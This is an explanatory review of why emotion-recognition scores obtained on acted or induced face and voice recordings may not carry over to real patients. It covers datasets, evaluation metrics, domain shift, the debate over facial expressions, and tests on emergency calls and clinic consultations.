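# Emotion recognition on real patients: why scores from acted and simulated data may not carry over

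## What emotion-recognition tests measure and why scores may not carry over

Emotion recognition software infers what a person is feeling from a recording, usually of the face or voice. Its output can be a category, such as anger or sadness, or a number, such as the intensity of pain. Engineers have developed the technology mostly on actors and healthy volunteers, and they would like to use it in medicine, among other fields. Clinicians learn about pain mainly by asking, but newborns and barely conscious patients cannot answer. Automated voice agents now phone patients for routine follow-up, and no service has the staff to listen to every call for signs that a patient is becoming upset.

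Developers cite test scores to argue for such systems. But a program that picks the right emotion in 80% of test recordings may not be right about four patients in five, for reasons that have as much to do with how the tests work as with the program.

### How developers build and score a system

Developers start with recordings that each have a reference label, the answer used to judge whether the system's output is right. The label might be the emotion a director asked an actor to show, the majority vote of a few listeners, or a patient's score on a questionnaire. Developers then split the labelled recordings into three sets, as *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes for medical scans. They use the training set to fit the model's internal parameters and the validation set to check, during training, whether the model has begun to memorise its examples.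 They leave the held-out test set untouched until the end, because using it repeatedly during development produces scores that are too high.

The training and test sets must contain different people. If the same actor's voice is in both, the model can score well just by learning that actor's habits. Many studies therefore train on all but one person, test on that person, and repeat this for everyone in the dataset. On its page *The BioVid Heat Pain Database*, the University of Magdeburg asks users of its pain recordings to do this, and adds that tuning a system on the whole collection beforehand will bias the estimate of its performance.

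Even with these precautions, the test data closely resembles the training data. The held-out people sat in the same studio as the others and followed the same instructions, and the same annotators labelled them. Castro and colleagues warn that test scores often fail to represent performance on new clinical data, though developers usually assume they do. This problem is called domain shift, which means any difference between the data used to build a system and the data it processes in use.

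### Acted, induced and spontaneous data

Acted data are recordings of people told to show an emotion. The standard example in speech research is IEMOCAP, a fixed, labelled dataset used as a benchmark to score and compare systems. For *IEMOCAP*, Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008) recorded ten actors, seven professionals and three drama students, at the University of Southern California. Working in pairs, a man and a woman performed memorised scenes from plays and then improvised scenes meant to bring out happiness, anger, sadness, frustration or a neutral state. In one improvised scene, an airline has lost a passenger's bag and offers $50 for it. In another, a customer reaches a human being after talking to a machine for half an hour.

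The recordings last about 12 hours and contain 10,039 speaking turns, averaging 4.5 seconds and 11.4 words each. Three students labelled each turn after watching the video in order, and the majority label was used, but a quarter of the turns had no majority. The literature often calls the improvised half "spontaneous", which is confusing because the actors chose their own words but had been asked to express particular emotions, such as anger.

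*The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* (Livingstone and Russo, 2018) describes a stricter dataset. The investigators auditioned 58 actors and hired the 24 whose expressions rated best, all aged 21 to 33. The actors spoke two fixed sentences in eight emotional tones, most of them at two intensities, and the investigators kept the best two of several takes. Each recording's label is the emotion the actor intended. A convenience sample of students, who listened for course credit, identified that emotion from the voice alone 58% of the time at normal intensity and 67% at strong intensity. Even after auditions and hand-picked takes, then, listeners often missed the intended emotion. A classifier could beat them by learning how these 24 people carry out an instruction, which would not obviously help it with anyone else.

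Induced data record real reactions that an experimenter provokes. For BioVid, researchers at Magdeburg and Ulm applied heat to 90 people at four levels between the temperature each person first found painful and the highest they could tolerate. They applied each level 20 times, holding the peak temperature for four seconds. The label is the heat level, so nobody has to judge how much pain a face shows. The participants were healthy adults aged 18 to 65, according to the scoping review *Pain assessment using physiological responses/markers in different types of pain*. They knew the heat would stop. They also posed pain on request, so BioVid is one of the few collections with both real and posed pain expressions from the same people. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions of Emotion*, classify reactions to heat, smells and film clips as "spontaneous",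 as does much of the research on facial expressions.

Spontaneous data in the narrower sense record behaviour that nobody asked for or tried to provoke. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations*, Yeung, He and colleagues (2026) took 65 stretches of speech, 31 from patients and 34 from relatives, from recordings made with microphones clipped to clinicians in Shenzhen. Annotators labelled 38 of them neutral and three angry. The speakers had agreed to be recorded, though, and the hospital planned to put edited videos of the consultations on social media, which may have made some speakers more restrained.

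Researchers use actors partly because privacy makes it harder to use recordings of other people. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) studied calls between eye patients and an automated voice agent, with the patients' consent, but the recordings are proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the tests. Busso and colleagues found television footage unattractive because copyright and privacy prevent wide distribution and researchers cannot choose where the microphone goes. Posed expressions are also easier to collect, although IEMOCAP still took about 20 months from design to final processing.

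A model needs many examples of each emotion class. Actors can express fear as often as a study's design requires, but recordings of real speakers may contain few examples of some emotions. *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition* (Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers, 2021) used real calls to a French medical emergency line. Almost 80% of the callers' speech segments were neutral, even though these were emergency calls. Only 4% of the 807 callers expressed all four of the emotion classes under study, whereas every actor in IEMOCAP did.

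Busso and Narayanan (2008), two of the researchers behind these collections, argue in *Recording audio visual emotional databases from actors* that the main fault may lie in the ad hoc way researchers draw emotion out of actors, rather than in acting itself. They offer IEMOCAP's dialogues as a better method. Their point is fair for isolated sentences read in an angry voice, but better direction doesn't change the actors' ages or the fact that they are healthy.

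### Recall, balanced accuracy, kappa and correlation

Recall is the share of true cases that a system finds:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

If 40 turns express frustration and the system flags 30 of them, its recall for frustration is 75%. Specificity is the share of turns without frustration that the system correctly leaves unflagged.

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the recalls of all classes, so a common class cannot dominate it. On the Shenzhen recordings, SenseVoice, one of the models that Yeung and colleagues tried, correctly identified 97.4% of the neutral utterances, half of the six happy ones, and none of the sad, fearful, angry or surprised ones. Its ordinary accuracy was 40 out of 65, or 61.5%, but its balanced accuracy was (97.4 + 50 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6, or 24.6%. A program that answered "neutral" every time would have had an ordinary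 accuracy of 58.5% and a balanced accuracy of 16.7%.

Papers name these measures inconsistently. Speech papers usually call balanced accuracy "unweighted accuracy" (UA) and ordinary accuracy "weighted accuracy". Yeung and colleagues instead call ordinary accuracy "unweighted accuracy" and balanced accuracy "weighted sample accuracy". They also report a "macro-averaged per-class accuracy" of 87.2% for the same 40 right answers. That measure counts every utterance correctly left out of a class as correct, so a model that never labels an utterance angry is still about 95% accurate on anger, because only three of the 65 utterances were angry.

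Kappa measures agreement between annotators beyond what luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 turns, each marks 10 as frustrated, and they agree on 86. Their agreement is only slightly above chance, because two people who each marked 10% of turns at random would agree on 82 turns on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. If each annotator had marked half the turns as frustrated, the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

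Kappa varies a lot in practice. Pairs of Michael and colleagues' annotators reached 0.67 to 0.78 on the patient calls. IEMOCAP's students reached 0.27, on a version of kappa for more than two raters, and the Shenzhen median was 0.23. Part of the difference comes from the task, because Michael and colleagues asked only whether a turn was frustrated, while IEMOCAP's students chose among ten categories. Still, readers should be careful with any accuracy figure based on labels with a low kappa. When annotators split on a recording, a system marked wrong may have given the same answer as the minority.

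Correlation applies when the output is a number, such as a pain rating or a position on a scale. Two common scales are valence, how pleasant a state is, and arousal or activation, how energetic it is. A correlation of 1 means that the system's numbers lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the reference numbers, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means a falling straight line. A high correlation doesn't mean that the system's numbers match the reference numbers. If four patients rate their pain 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the system outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1, but a nurse who relies on the system and acts only on ratings above 5 would miss the patients who rated their pain 6 and 8.

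### Four reasons a score can fail to carry over

The most familiar reason scores may not carry over is that recordings of patients differ from those of actors. Patients may be decades older than the actors, and illness can slow speech or stiffen a face. Clinics are noisy, and telephones cut off part of the sound. Michael and colleagues also found a large difference in turn length, with about 59% of patient turns in their calls being one or two words long, compared with 13% in IEMOCAP. Some of that difference may come from how the recordings were divided into turns, because IEMOCAP's makers did not treat listening noises such as "mmhh" as separate turns.

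Researchers can easily test some of these suspicions by degrading the acted recordings. Michael and colleagues passed the IEMOCAP audio through a simulated telephone line. One model's score fell from 83.3% to 82.2% and another's rose from 80.0% to 83.3%, so telephone sound quality was probably not the problem for those models.

A change in the mix of classes does its damage even when the signal stays the same. Take a frustration detector with 80% recall and 80% specificity, and suppose that both figures hold exactly when it moves to a new service. It processes 1,000 utterances. If half are frustrated, it catches 400 of the 500 and wrongly flags 100 of the rest, so 80% of its alarms are right. If only 100 are frustrated, it catches 80, but it now has 900 other utterances to be wrong about and flags 180 of them. Of its 260 alarms, 31% are right. In general, with p as the share of utterances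 that are truly frustrated:

share of alarms that are right = (recall × p) / (recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

| Frustrated utterances per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Missed cases among cleared utterances | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% | 100 of 500 | 80% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% | 20 of 740 | 80% |
| 20 | 16 | 196 | 8% | 4 of 788 | 80% |

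Accuracy and balanced accuracy both stay at 80%, so neither shows the problem. When 100 of 1,000 utterances are frustrated, a program that never flagged any would be 90% accurate. As frustration gets rarer, though, an utterance that the detector doesn't flag is increasingly likely to be not frustrated.

The example is realistic. Half the patient turns in Michael and colleagues' main test set were frustrated, but when they labelled every usable patient turn in 24 further calls, only 11.5% were. They had searched for calls likely to contain frustration, so the everyday rate is presumably even lower. Developers can adjust a model for the new mix of emotions if they know it, so this is the easiest of the four problems to address.

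Recognizing emotion is harder when a familiar signal means something else in a patient. An actor who speaks softly in a monotone is probably playing someone calm or sad, but a person with Parkinson's disease may speak that way in any mood. Yeung and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their clinic, though they did not test for it. Patients used to long-term symptoms may describe them in a flat voice that hides their distress, and the models may classify that voice as neutral. If so, neither cleaner audio nor training on noisier recordings of actors will help. Developers will need labelled recordings of patients, possibly of the same patient on different days.

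Finally, the reference label may reflect something other than the patient's state. In IEMOCAP, six of the actors later labelled their own improvised turns. Their labels matched the listeners' consensus 60% of the time, compared with 79% for individual listeners. The comparison favours the listeners, because their votes made up the consensus, and Busso and colleagues note that the actors also knew what the recording was meant to produce. Even so, listeners often heard a different emotion from the one the speaker meant or felt.

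BioVid's labels record the heat applied to each person, but 20 of the 87 people in the standard video set showed no visible reaction to it. No camera-based system can tell how much pain someone is in from a face that does not move. The University of Magdeburg therefore also defines an easier test on the other 67 people, but a hospital cannot leave out patients who show no visible reaction.

A posed face gives a test no real feeling to check answers against. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that tests on posed faces can show only what observers perceive, and psychologists dispute how far any expression reveals a feeling. Unlike the other three faults, this one can occur without any shift between acted data and patient data. If listeners' votes supply the labels for both actors and patients, a system can score equally well on both and still give a doctor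 only a prediction of how listeners would label the patient's emotion.

Castro and colleagues sort the shifts that can lower a model's score on new data into five types: changes in the population, the recording equipment, the prevalence of a condition, the way the condition shows itself, and the way people annotate it. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* applied this list to a model whose performance had dropped between institutions and found all five types relevant. For example, patients at one hospital were younger, and 27 of its 103 cases were malignant, compared with 36 of 78 at the other. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that such shifts occur together more often than not. A drop in score alone therefore rarely shows what caused it.

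### Three study designs

A study of transfer is most informative when it runs the same trained model on both acted and patient data. Michael and colleagues gave three general-purpose AI models 150 turns from patient calls and 150 acted turns from IEMOCAP. They chose acted turns similar in length to the patients', kept both sets close to half frustrated, and had the same three people label everything. Balanced accuracy was 8.1 percentage points lower on the patients, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 15.6. Because the models were the same, the drop must come from the recordings or their labels. Length and class mix are mostly ruled out, but age, subject matter or any other difference between the sets could explain it. The result suggests that an acted benchmark overstates how well these models will do with patients. It doesn't show that training on acted emotion fails, because none of the models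 had been specially trained on it.

Deschamps-Berger and colleagues tested that second claim. They trained a small neural network on IEMOCAP's improvised scenes to tell anger from neutral speech. It scored 81.1% balanced accuracy on actors who were not in its training data, but 61.9% on the French emergency calls, where guessing gives 50%.

Another design is to train one architecture separately on each kind of data and test each version only on the kind it was trained on. The same team did this, and the version trained on emergency calls reached 76.9%, compared with 81.1% for the other version. The calls were therefore somewhat harder to learn from, but this comparison doesn't measure transfer, because neither version was tested on the other kind of data.

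The actor-trained network lost 19 points on the calls, and training on calls recovered 15 of them. Most of the loss therefore came from a mismatch between the two collections, and little came from real callers being inherently hard to read. However, the mismatch includes a move from English to French and from a studio to a telephone, and the team says it cannot tell how much of the fall is due to differences in task and language. Their comparison on four emotions, 63.0% for actors and 45.6% for callers, is weaker evidence because the network had to recognise sadness and happiness in the actors, but fear and a broad "positive" class in the callers.

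The simplest design is to test an off-the-shelf model on patients only, as Yeung and colleagues did. This can show whether a model is fit for a particular clinic. SenseVoice detected none of the 14 sad or fearful utterances, so a clinic that wants to notice sad or frightened people should not rely on it. But the design does not measure how much accuracy drops between acted speech and patients' speech, and published scores cannot reliably fill that gap. SenseVoice's developers reported 65.7% ordinary accuracy on IEMOCAP, and it got 61.5% in Shenzhen, where answering "neutral" every time would have got 58.5%. The two tests also differ in language, categories and annotators. The design also cannot show whether errors come from poor transfer or from speech that is hard for any system. Testing that would require training a model on the clinic's own recordings, and 65 utterances are far too few.

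## Facial classifiers on posed and spontaneous expressions

Moving a system from actors to patients changes age, health, language and surroundings all at once. Several teams have come closer to isolating the effect of posing on scores by running the same software on the faces of healthy adults who posed an expression and healthy adults who were reacting to something. Nearly all of these reactions were induced, usually with film clips, although the papers call them "spontaneous".

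### Eight commercial classifiers in 2020

By 2020 at least 16 companies were selling software for recognising emotions in faces, and the few independent tests had mostly used posed expressions. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) tested eight of the products on 937 short videos. Of these, 467 came from BU-4DFE, a database of 78 people, mostly students and staff at a university in Binghamton, New York, acting out anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise on a psychologist's instructions. The other 470 came from UT-Dallas, a database of students reacting to ten minutes of film and television scenes. Fourteen volunteers also watched and labelled every video.

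These products score each emotion in every frame. The researchers converted the scores to odds, added them up over the video and took the emotion with the largest total as the program's classification.

The volunteers chose the expected label 72% of the time, while the products averaged 54%, with scores from 48% to 62%. Emotient's Facet scored highest, followed by FaceReader at 57%. Researchers have also tried FaceReader on older faces and faces in pain.

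Those figures combine posed and induced videos. The best two products came close to the human volunteers on the posed videos, but most products did worse on the induced ones, though still better than chance. In a companion study, *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020) found that Facet got 68% of the posed videos in BU-4DFE right and 58% of the induced videos in UT-Dallas.

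Ten points probably understates the problem, because the two databases contain different mixes of emotions. BU-4DFE has nearly equal numbers of each. In the UT-Dallas videos that Dupré and colleagues used, 196 of the 470 showed happiness, the emotion that software recognises best. A program that answered "happiness" every time would have scored 42% there and 17% on BU-4DFE. Only 13 of the UT-Dallas videos showed fear and only three showed anger, so a clinic that wants to notice frightened or angry people can learn very little from the study.

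The labels differ too. A BU-4DFE label is the emotion the psychologist asked for. The makers of the UT-Dallas database watched the recordings and decided what each one showed, but published no check on those decisions. In Dublin City University's announcement of the results, *New research shows Artificial Intelligence still lags behind humans* (2020), Dupré warned companies that the products measure how well a face matches the expression expected for an emotion, not the emotion itself.

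A weak classifier can still be useful if its confidence scores are low when it is wrong, because staff can then ignore those answers. Dupré and colleagues found that agreement among the volunteers separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. The products' confidence scores did this significantly less well on both posed and induced videos, although for four of the eight products they worked better on the induced videos.

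### Closeness to the textbook expression

Most facial classifiers follow basic emotion theory, popularized by the psychologist Paul Ekman. According to this theory, a handful of emotions each have a distinctive pattern of facial movements. The Facial Action Coding System (FACS) numbers the visible movements as action units, and its manual lists the combinations that go with each emotion. Happiness, for example, combines action unit 6 (raising the cheeks) with action unit 12 (pulling up the corners of the lips).

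Software that looks for these patterns should do best on people who produce them neatly. Krumhuber and colleagues tested this by running Facet on 3,812 videos from 14 databases, nine posed and five induced. Facet correctly classified about 70% of the posed videos and 45% of the induced ones.

Besides naming an emotion, Facet estimates how likely it is that each of 20 action units is present. The researchers used those estimates to score how close each face came to the textbook. They took the action units in a listed combination, added up Facet's confidence in each, and multiplied the sum by a weight:

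closeness score = weight × summed confidence in the action units of the combination

The weight was 1 for a full textbook pattern and 0.75 for a major variant, so the same summed confidence that would give a face a score of 40 for the full pattern would give it 30 for a variant.

Posed videos averaged 51 and induced ones 34. Closeness also predicted whether Facet got a video right. A video one standard deviation closer to the textbook had about 2.9 times the odds of a correct answer (regression coefficient 1.05), enough to raise a 50% chance to 74%. Closeness explained 26% of the variation in accuracy.

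Even 26% may be too high, because Facet supplied both measurements. If a turned head hides the corners of the mouth, Facet's confidence scores for the action units fall and it is more likely to misclassify the emotion, regardless of the person's expression. This is a real concern here because faces in the induced videos tended to be smaller in the frame and to move more, and Facet did worse when heads tilted or shifted position. Trained FACS coders could have coded the movements independently.

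The results for individual databases support the textbook explanation better than the averages do. Facet scored 97% on two posed databases, ADFES and CK, whose makers told people to perform a particular expression or movement. But it scored 34% on GEMEP, in which actors play out emotional scenes with less direction. It scored 58% on the students in Dallas, who were not acting, and 26% to 43% on the other four induced databases. So posing raises the score mainly when the poser copies the textbook expression, and a buyer who hears that a product was tested on actors should ask what the actors were told to do.

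### People also find unposed faces harder

An earlier experiment by Yitzhak and colleagues, which Dupré and colleagues describe, supports the idea that the software has learned poses and fails on real-life expressions. A forerunner of Facet recognised 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21% of subtle ones. People's accuracy fell only from 88% to 79%, so the subtle faces evidently still contained information that the software missed.

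However, people are also less accurate on induced reactions. In a smaller part of the 14-database study, 124 people and Facet judged 162 of the videos. Both were right about 65% of the time and did better on posed faces. The gap, calculated from the reported effect sizes, was about 20 percentage points for each. A separate study, *Emotion recognition from posed and spontaneous dynamic expressions* (Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues), found that the software beat people on posed faces with textbook patterns and roughly matched them on induced ones. Both again did worse on the induced faces.

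This makes it hard to attribute the whole drop to the software. The induced face may show less expression, or the label may be wrong, and a better classifier wouldn't help much in either case. If a study reports only the software's scores on the two kinds of video, readers can't distinguish these possibilities from a real failure to generalise. Human scores on the same videos help, as they did in the experiment with subtle faces.

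Databases also differ in their people, cameras and lighting, which weakens comparisons between them. In *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions*, Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by filming the same people twice in the same room. They asked 40 Dutch and 39 Chinese volunteers to retell events in which they had felt each of eight emotions, and later to pose each emotion without speaking. Viewers from the same country then watched silent clips and chose among the eight emotions, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

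| Viewers | Posed | While retelling an event |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 32% | 19% |
| Chinese | 40% | 19% |

The drop affected emotions a clinic would particularly want to notice. Dutch viewers recognised posed anger 37% of the time, posed sadness 34% and posed fear 28%. When people were retelling an event, recognition of all three fell to between 15% and 17%, which was not reliably better than guessing.

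Real fear in an emergency department may be easier to see than fear in these retellings. The Dutch volunteers rated what they felt while retelling at 5.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.0 for the original event. They were also talking, and mouth movements without sound can be confusing. The two columns also use different definitions of a correct answer, which is the emotion the person was trying to show in a posed clip and the emotion the person was recalling in a retelling.

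There is also a physical reason to expect a difference. Dawel and colleagues point out that the brain controls facial muscles through one voluntary and one involuntary system, and that neurological damage can disable either. Some patients can smile on request but don't smile when something pleases them, and others show the reverse. Software calibrated on such a patient's posed expressions could badly mislead a clinic.

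The same researchers had people rate how genuine the expressions looked in four sources of face pictures. Two thirds of face-perception studies from 2000 to 2020 used at least one of them. Sixteen people rated each picture. On average across the four sources, raters judged 72% of the disgusted faces, 68% of the angry ones and 60% of the fearful ones to be fake, but only 7% of the happy ones. A test built from these pictures therefore confounds how positive an emotion is with how genuine it looks, since happiness is the only clearly positive emotion and also the one that looks real.

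Dawel and colleagues want researchers to replace pictures of posed expressions, for most purposes, with induced expressions and "naturalistic" ones filmed outside the laboratory. In support, they cite studies in which people with paranoid schizophrenia were worse than healthy people at reading posed faces but better at reading spontaneous ones. They also recommend that makers of new collections record, where possible, what the filmed person reported feeling.

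### The dispute over the reference label

Some psychologists think that even good recordings of faces would not reliably reveal specific emotions. Barrett and colleagues (2019) argued this in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of the research on facial movements. Two of their standards correspond to recall (for example, how often angry people scowl) and specificity (how rarely people scowl when they are not angry). In their reading, the evidence falls short on both, and the link between facial movements and emotions also varies with culture and situation.

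Some of Facet's errors fit this view. In three of the induced databases, it labelled surprise and fear as happiness in 50% to 91% of cases. Krumhuber and colleagues suggest that smiles may explain such errors, and people do smile when startled in a laboratory. If the label is "fear" because the task was meant to frighten, a program that detects the smile is marked wrong even though it measured the face correctly. *The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) compared spontaneous expressions with what people said they had felt. The two were only weakly consistent, and neither human observers nor an automatic classifier could infer the feeling with much accuracy.

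The strongest reply comes from research outside the laboratory. A student who watches a film clip alone may feel little and have no reason to show it. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used neural networks to analyse 6 million online videos from 144 countries. Each of 16 kinds of expression tended to appear in particular contexts, and 70% of that pattern was the same across 12 regions of the world. This consistency is hard to explain if facial expressions vary as freely as Barrett's side sometimes suggests.

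But the study links facial expressions to situations, not feelings. The network that labelled the expressions was trained on human ratings, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. People also choose which videos to upload, and they may prefer ones where everyone reacts as expected.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Dawel and colleagues describe general agreement that certain expressions accompany certain emotions more often than chance would predict, but they add that the link is weak and variable. Such a link can show up clearly across millions of videos and still be a poor basis for judging how one patient feels. Clinics need evidence that expressions are a sound basis for judging individual patients, and the video study provides only evidence of a pattern across many videos, so on present evidence Barrett's side has the stronger argument about medical use.

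The two views also lead to different expectations for patients. If Barrett and colleagues are right, a program trained on patients' faces will learn how observers label those faces, but it won't judge well what a particular patient feels unless it also has information about the situation and how that patient usually shows emotion. If Cowen and Keltner are right, patients' expressions should fit their circumstances much as other people's do, and a model trained on enough natural footage should work in a clinic, at least for patients who can still move their faces normally. Testing the retrained program against patients' own reports, where patients can give them, could settle the matter. Both views predict that retraining will improve the program's score against observers' labels, so that score can't show which view is right.

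### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The 2020 scores are out of date. Facet is no longer sold because Apple bought its maker, and developers have since moved to large neural networks trained on photographs from the internet. The gap between posed and unposed faces persists in this newer software, although recent tests isolate the effect of posing less well than the older ones did.

*Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, 2026) tested five freely available models on photographs of children. On posed studio photographs, four of the five scored between 89% and 96%, and the fifth scored 66%. On CAFE, a set of more varied portraits of young children, at least some of them still posed, the five scored between 49% and 64%. They scored similarly on varied photographs of adults (44% to 68%), so the children's age is probably not the main reason for the drop.

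On video of children's unposed reactions, the models were barely useful. In one collection they scored between 30% and 42%, when answering "happy" every time would have scored 34%. In another, they ranked a clip with a given emotion above a clip without it 54% to 62% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Besides being unposed, the children in these videos talk and move, while the models judge single frames. The team therefore concludes that such footage needs models that follow a face over time.

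The models also shared an error that comes from the textbook patterns. A dropped jaw (action unit 26) is part of the standard expression of surprise, and on average the models labelled 56% of the fearful faces in CAFE as surprised and only 38% as fearful. People make this mistake less often. In *Human Observers and Automated Assessment of Dynamic Emotional Facial Expressions* (Calvo, Fernández-Martín and colleagues, 2018), students labelled 19% of posed fearful faces as surprised. The models' accuracy on CAFE was 46% for faces with open mouths and 69% for those with closed mouths, and a gap of 10 to 21 points remained after adjustment for the different mix of emotions. Models may also misread patients whose mouths are open because they are breathless or talking.

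There is less evidence on general-purpose models that take both images and text. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 11,072 pictures from four standard collections. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 62% of the time. These collections have a reputation for natural faces, but one of them, SFEW, consists of stills from feature films. The study also has no studio-posed set for comparison, so it shows that varied faces were still hard for these models in 2025, but not how much posing would have helped.

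OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 23%, roughly what a program would get by always answering "neutral". The team blames blurry pictures, but much smaller models passed 50% on the same pictures, so a habit of answering "neutral" when in doubt seems a more likely cause than poor vision. The method researchers use to extract an answer can also greatly affect the score. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that scoring only a model's written answer can make it look worse than experts at fine-grained facial emotion when another method puts it ahead of them. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what a hospital could buy now.

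A few recent results look much better. *Facial Emotion Learning with Text-Guided Multiview Fusion via Vision-Language Model* (2025) reports 92.68% accuracy on BP4D-Spontaneous, a collection of induced reactions from 41 people. It tests transfer separately, by training on the posed faces of BU-4DFE, but only for happiness and disgust. *Self-Supervised Multi-View Representation Learning using Vision-Language Model for 3D/4D Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) uses the same two emotions. Action units predicted these two best in the 14-database study, so one would expect posed training to carry over most easily for them. Success with them is weak evidence of transfer for fear or sadness.

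Hallmen and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors inside the models. These models turn a face into a long list of numbers, which a final layer, the "head", converts into an emotion. The researchers kept the first part fixed, trained a simple new head on some of the children and tested it on others. Accuracy rose from 48–66% to 75–91%. The numbers therefore already contained most of the information needed, but the original head used it poorly.

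Training a new head needs far less data than training a new model. Data from a few dozen children was enough to raise accuracy by 13 to 28 points on the two largest sets of photographs. But a head adjusted to one dataset of children did not improve results on another, so a hospital would probably have to collect and label recordings of its own patients to get the same benefit.

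## Emergency calls and clinic consultations

Some researchers still propose emotion recognition for medical conversations after testing it only on actors. *Stacked convolutional neural network for emotion recognition using multi feature speech analysis* presents a network meant to help clinicians judge how patients feel during remote consultations. The network identified the emotion correctly in 99.93% of the recordings in one acted dataset and 93.30% of those in RAVDESS. It was right far more often than the students who rated the RAVDESS recordings, but this may only show how well it had learned those actors' habits.

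Three research teams have tested models on real medical speech, from a French emergency line, a dermatology clinic in Taipei and a spine clinic in Shenzhen.

### Why callers scored lower than actors

The French calls come from CEMO, a collection of about 20 hours of conversation between seven agents and several hundred callers to a medical advice line. *Real-life emotions detection* (Devillers and Vidrascu, 2006) describes the collection. The callers were patients, relatives, friends or carers, and sometimes two or three people spoke in one call. Two experts labelled each segment as neutral or with one or two of 20 emotions, and the team then merged these emotions into broad classes. The "fear" class ranges from embarrassment to panic, and in later work the "positive" class covers interest, compassion, amusement and relief. About 30% of the speech carried an emotion, compared with 11% in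 the team's earlier recordings from a financial call centre.

When Deschamps-Berger and colleagues trained their small network separately on each collection in 2021, its balanced accuracy with four classes was 63.0% for IEMOCAP's actors and 45.6% for the callers. That 17-point gap reflects how hard each collection is for the network, rather than a failure to transfer. The two collections differ in almost every way that could affect a score:

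| | IEMOCAP, improvised scenes | Emergency calls |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 10 actors | 485 callers |
| Share of women | 50% | 67% |
| Language | English | French |
| Speech per person | about 17 minutes | about 17 seconds |
| Average segment | 4.4 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Sampling rate | 16 kHz | 8 kHz |
| Neutral segments | 48% | 70% |
| Other classes | anger, sadness, happiness | anger, fear, positive |

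Several of these differences probably make the calls harder. Audio sampled at 8 kHz contains nothing above 4 kHz, so the network gets less of the sound. The network also processes three seconds of audio at a time and pads shorter segments with zeros. The median call segment lasts 1.1 seconds, so nearly two thirds of a typical input is padding.

But the callers' and actors' recordings differ just as much in language, sound quality, segment length and number of speakers when the network only has to distinguish anger from neutral speech, and on that task it scored just four points lower on callers (76.9%) than on actors (81.1%). Because guessing gives 50% with two classes and 25% with four, it is fairer to compare how much of the gap between guessing and a perfect score the network closed. With two classes, it closed 62% of the gap for actors and 54% for callers. With four, it closed 51% for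 actors and 27% for callers.

Much of the four-class gap therefore seems to come from the choice of emotions. Fear and the positive class in callers are apparently harder to recognize than sadness and happiness in actors, although short telephone segments may also harm fine distinctions more than coarse ones. The positive class seems to cause much of the difficulty. On the calls, the network separated negative from neutral speech with 77.5% balanced accuracy, but positive from negative speech with only 69.2%. The network may have relied on how agitated a voice sounded, and a relieved caller can sound as agitated as a frightened one.

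Deschamps-Berger and colleagues also cite the uncertainty of labels for real emotions. This explanation is weaker, because their two annotators reached a kappa of 0.61 on the callers, well above the 0.27 for IEMOCAP. Even allowing for IEMOCAP's longer list of categories, these figures are no reason to think the callers' labels were worse.

All the scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the best run of each experiment and chose whichever way of combining the three-second pieces worked best for it. They also left out 322 callers whose segments were all neutral. A live system would have to process those callers too, and could raise false alarms about them. Each of the five test rounds on IEMOCAP used a single actor, so one unusually expressive voice could have noticeably shifted the 63% score.

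It is also unclear how common each emotion is in the calls. Callers' segments were labelled neutral 68% of the time in the 2006 paper and 78% in the 2021 selection, but 41% in the team's count published in 2023. The 2021 study trained on 672 angry and 312 fearful segments, while the 2023 count has 417 angry and 7,397 fearful ones. The total number of caller segments also grew from about 10,800 to 17,679, so the researchers presumably divided or labelled the calls again. Predictions of a detector's false alarms based on these papers would therefore vary widely with the count used.

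### What pretrained models changed

The 2021 network had about 219,000 adjustable parameters and learned from the calls alone. The team then adapted several pretrained models to the calls in *Investigating Transformer Encoders and Fusion Strategies for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers, 2022). Pretrained models first learn general patterns from a large amount of unlabelled speech or text, so they need far fewer labelled examples. The audio model the team kept had learned from 3,000 hours of French, including some spontaneous telephone conversations.

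A year later, Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers (2023), in *Exploring Attention Mechanisms for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in an Emergency Call Center*, combined that audio model with a French text model. The recalls were:

| Input | Anger | Fear | Neutral | Positive | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 71.6% | 69.8% | 71.7% | 88.4% | 75.4% |
| Transcript | 61.0% | 60.7% | 73.2% | 85.6% | 70.1% |
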